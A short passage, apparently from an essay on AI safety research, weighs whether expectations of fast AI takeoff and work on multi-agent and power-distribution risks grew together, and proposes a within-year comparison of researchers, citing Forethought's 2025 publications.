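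AI agents could also have encouraged both lines of work. It is easier to believe that AI will speed up AI research when agents can write software, and that interactions between agents will cause trouble when thousands of them work for different companies. Both lines could then have grown together even if belief in fast takeoff, by itself, drew some people away from structural work.

Comparing people within the same year would avoid much of this difficulty, because they all see the same agents and work in a field of the same size. A study could compare researchers who expect one project to pull far ahead with those who expect several to stay close, after allowing for their training and employers. The 2025 texts allow only a crude version of that comparison, but in them the people who expected very fast progress were writing about rival states and the distribution of power. The research group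 Forethought published both Eth and Davidson's argument for a software intelligence explosion and MacAskill and Moorhouse's broader agenda in the same month.
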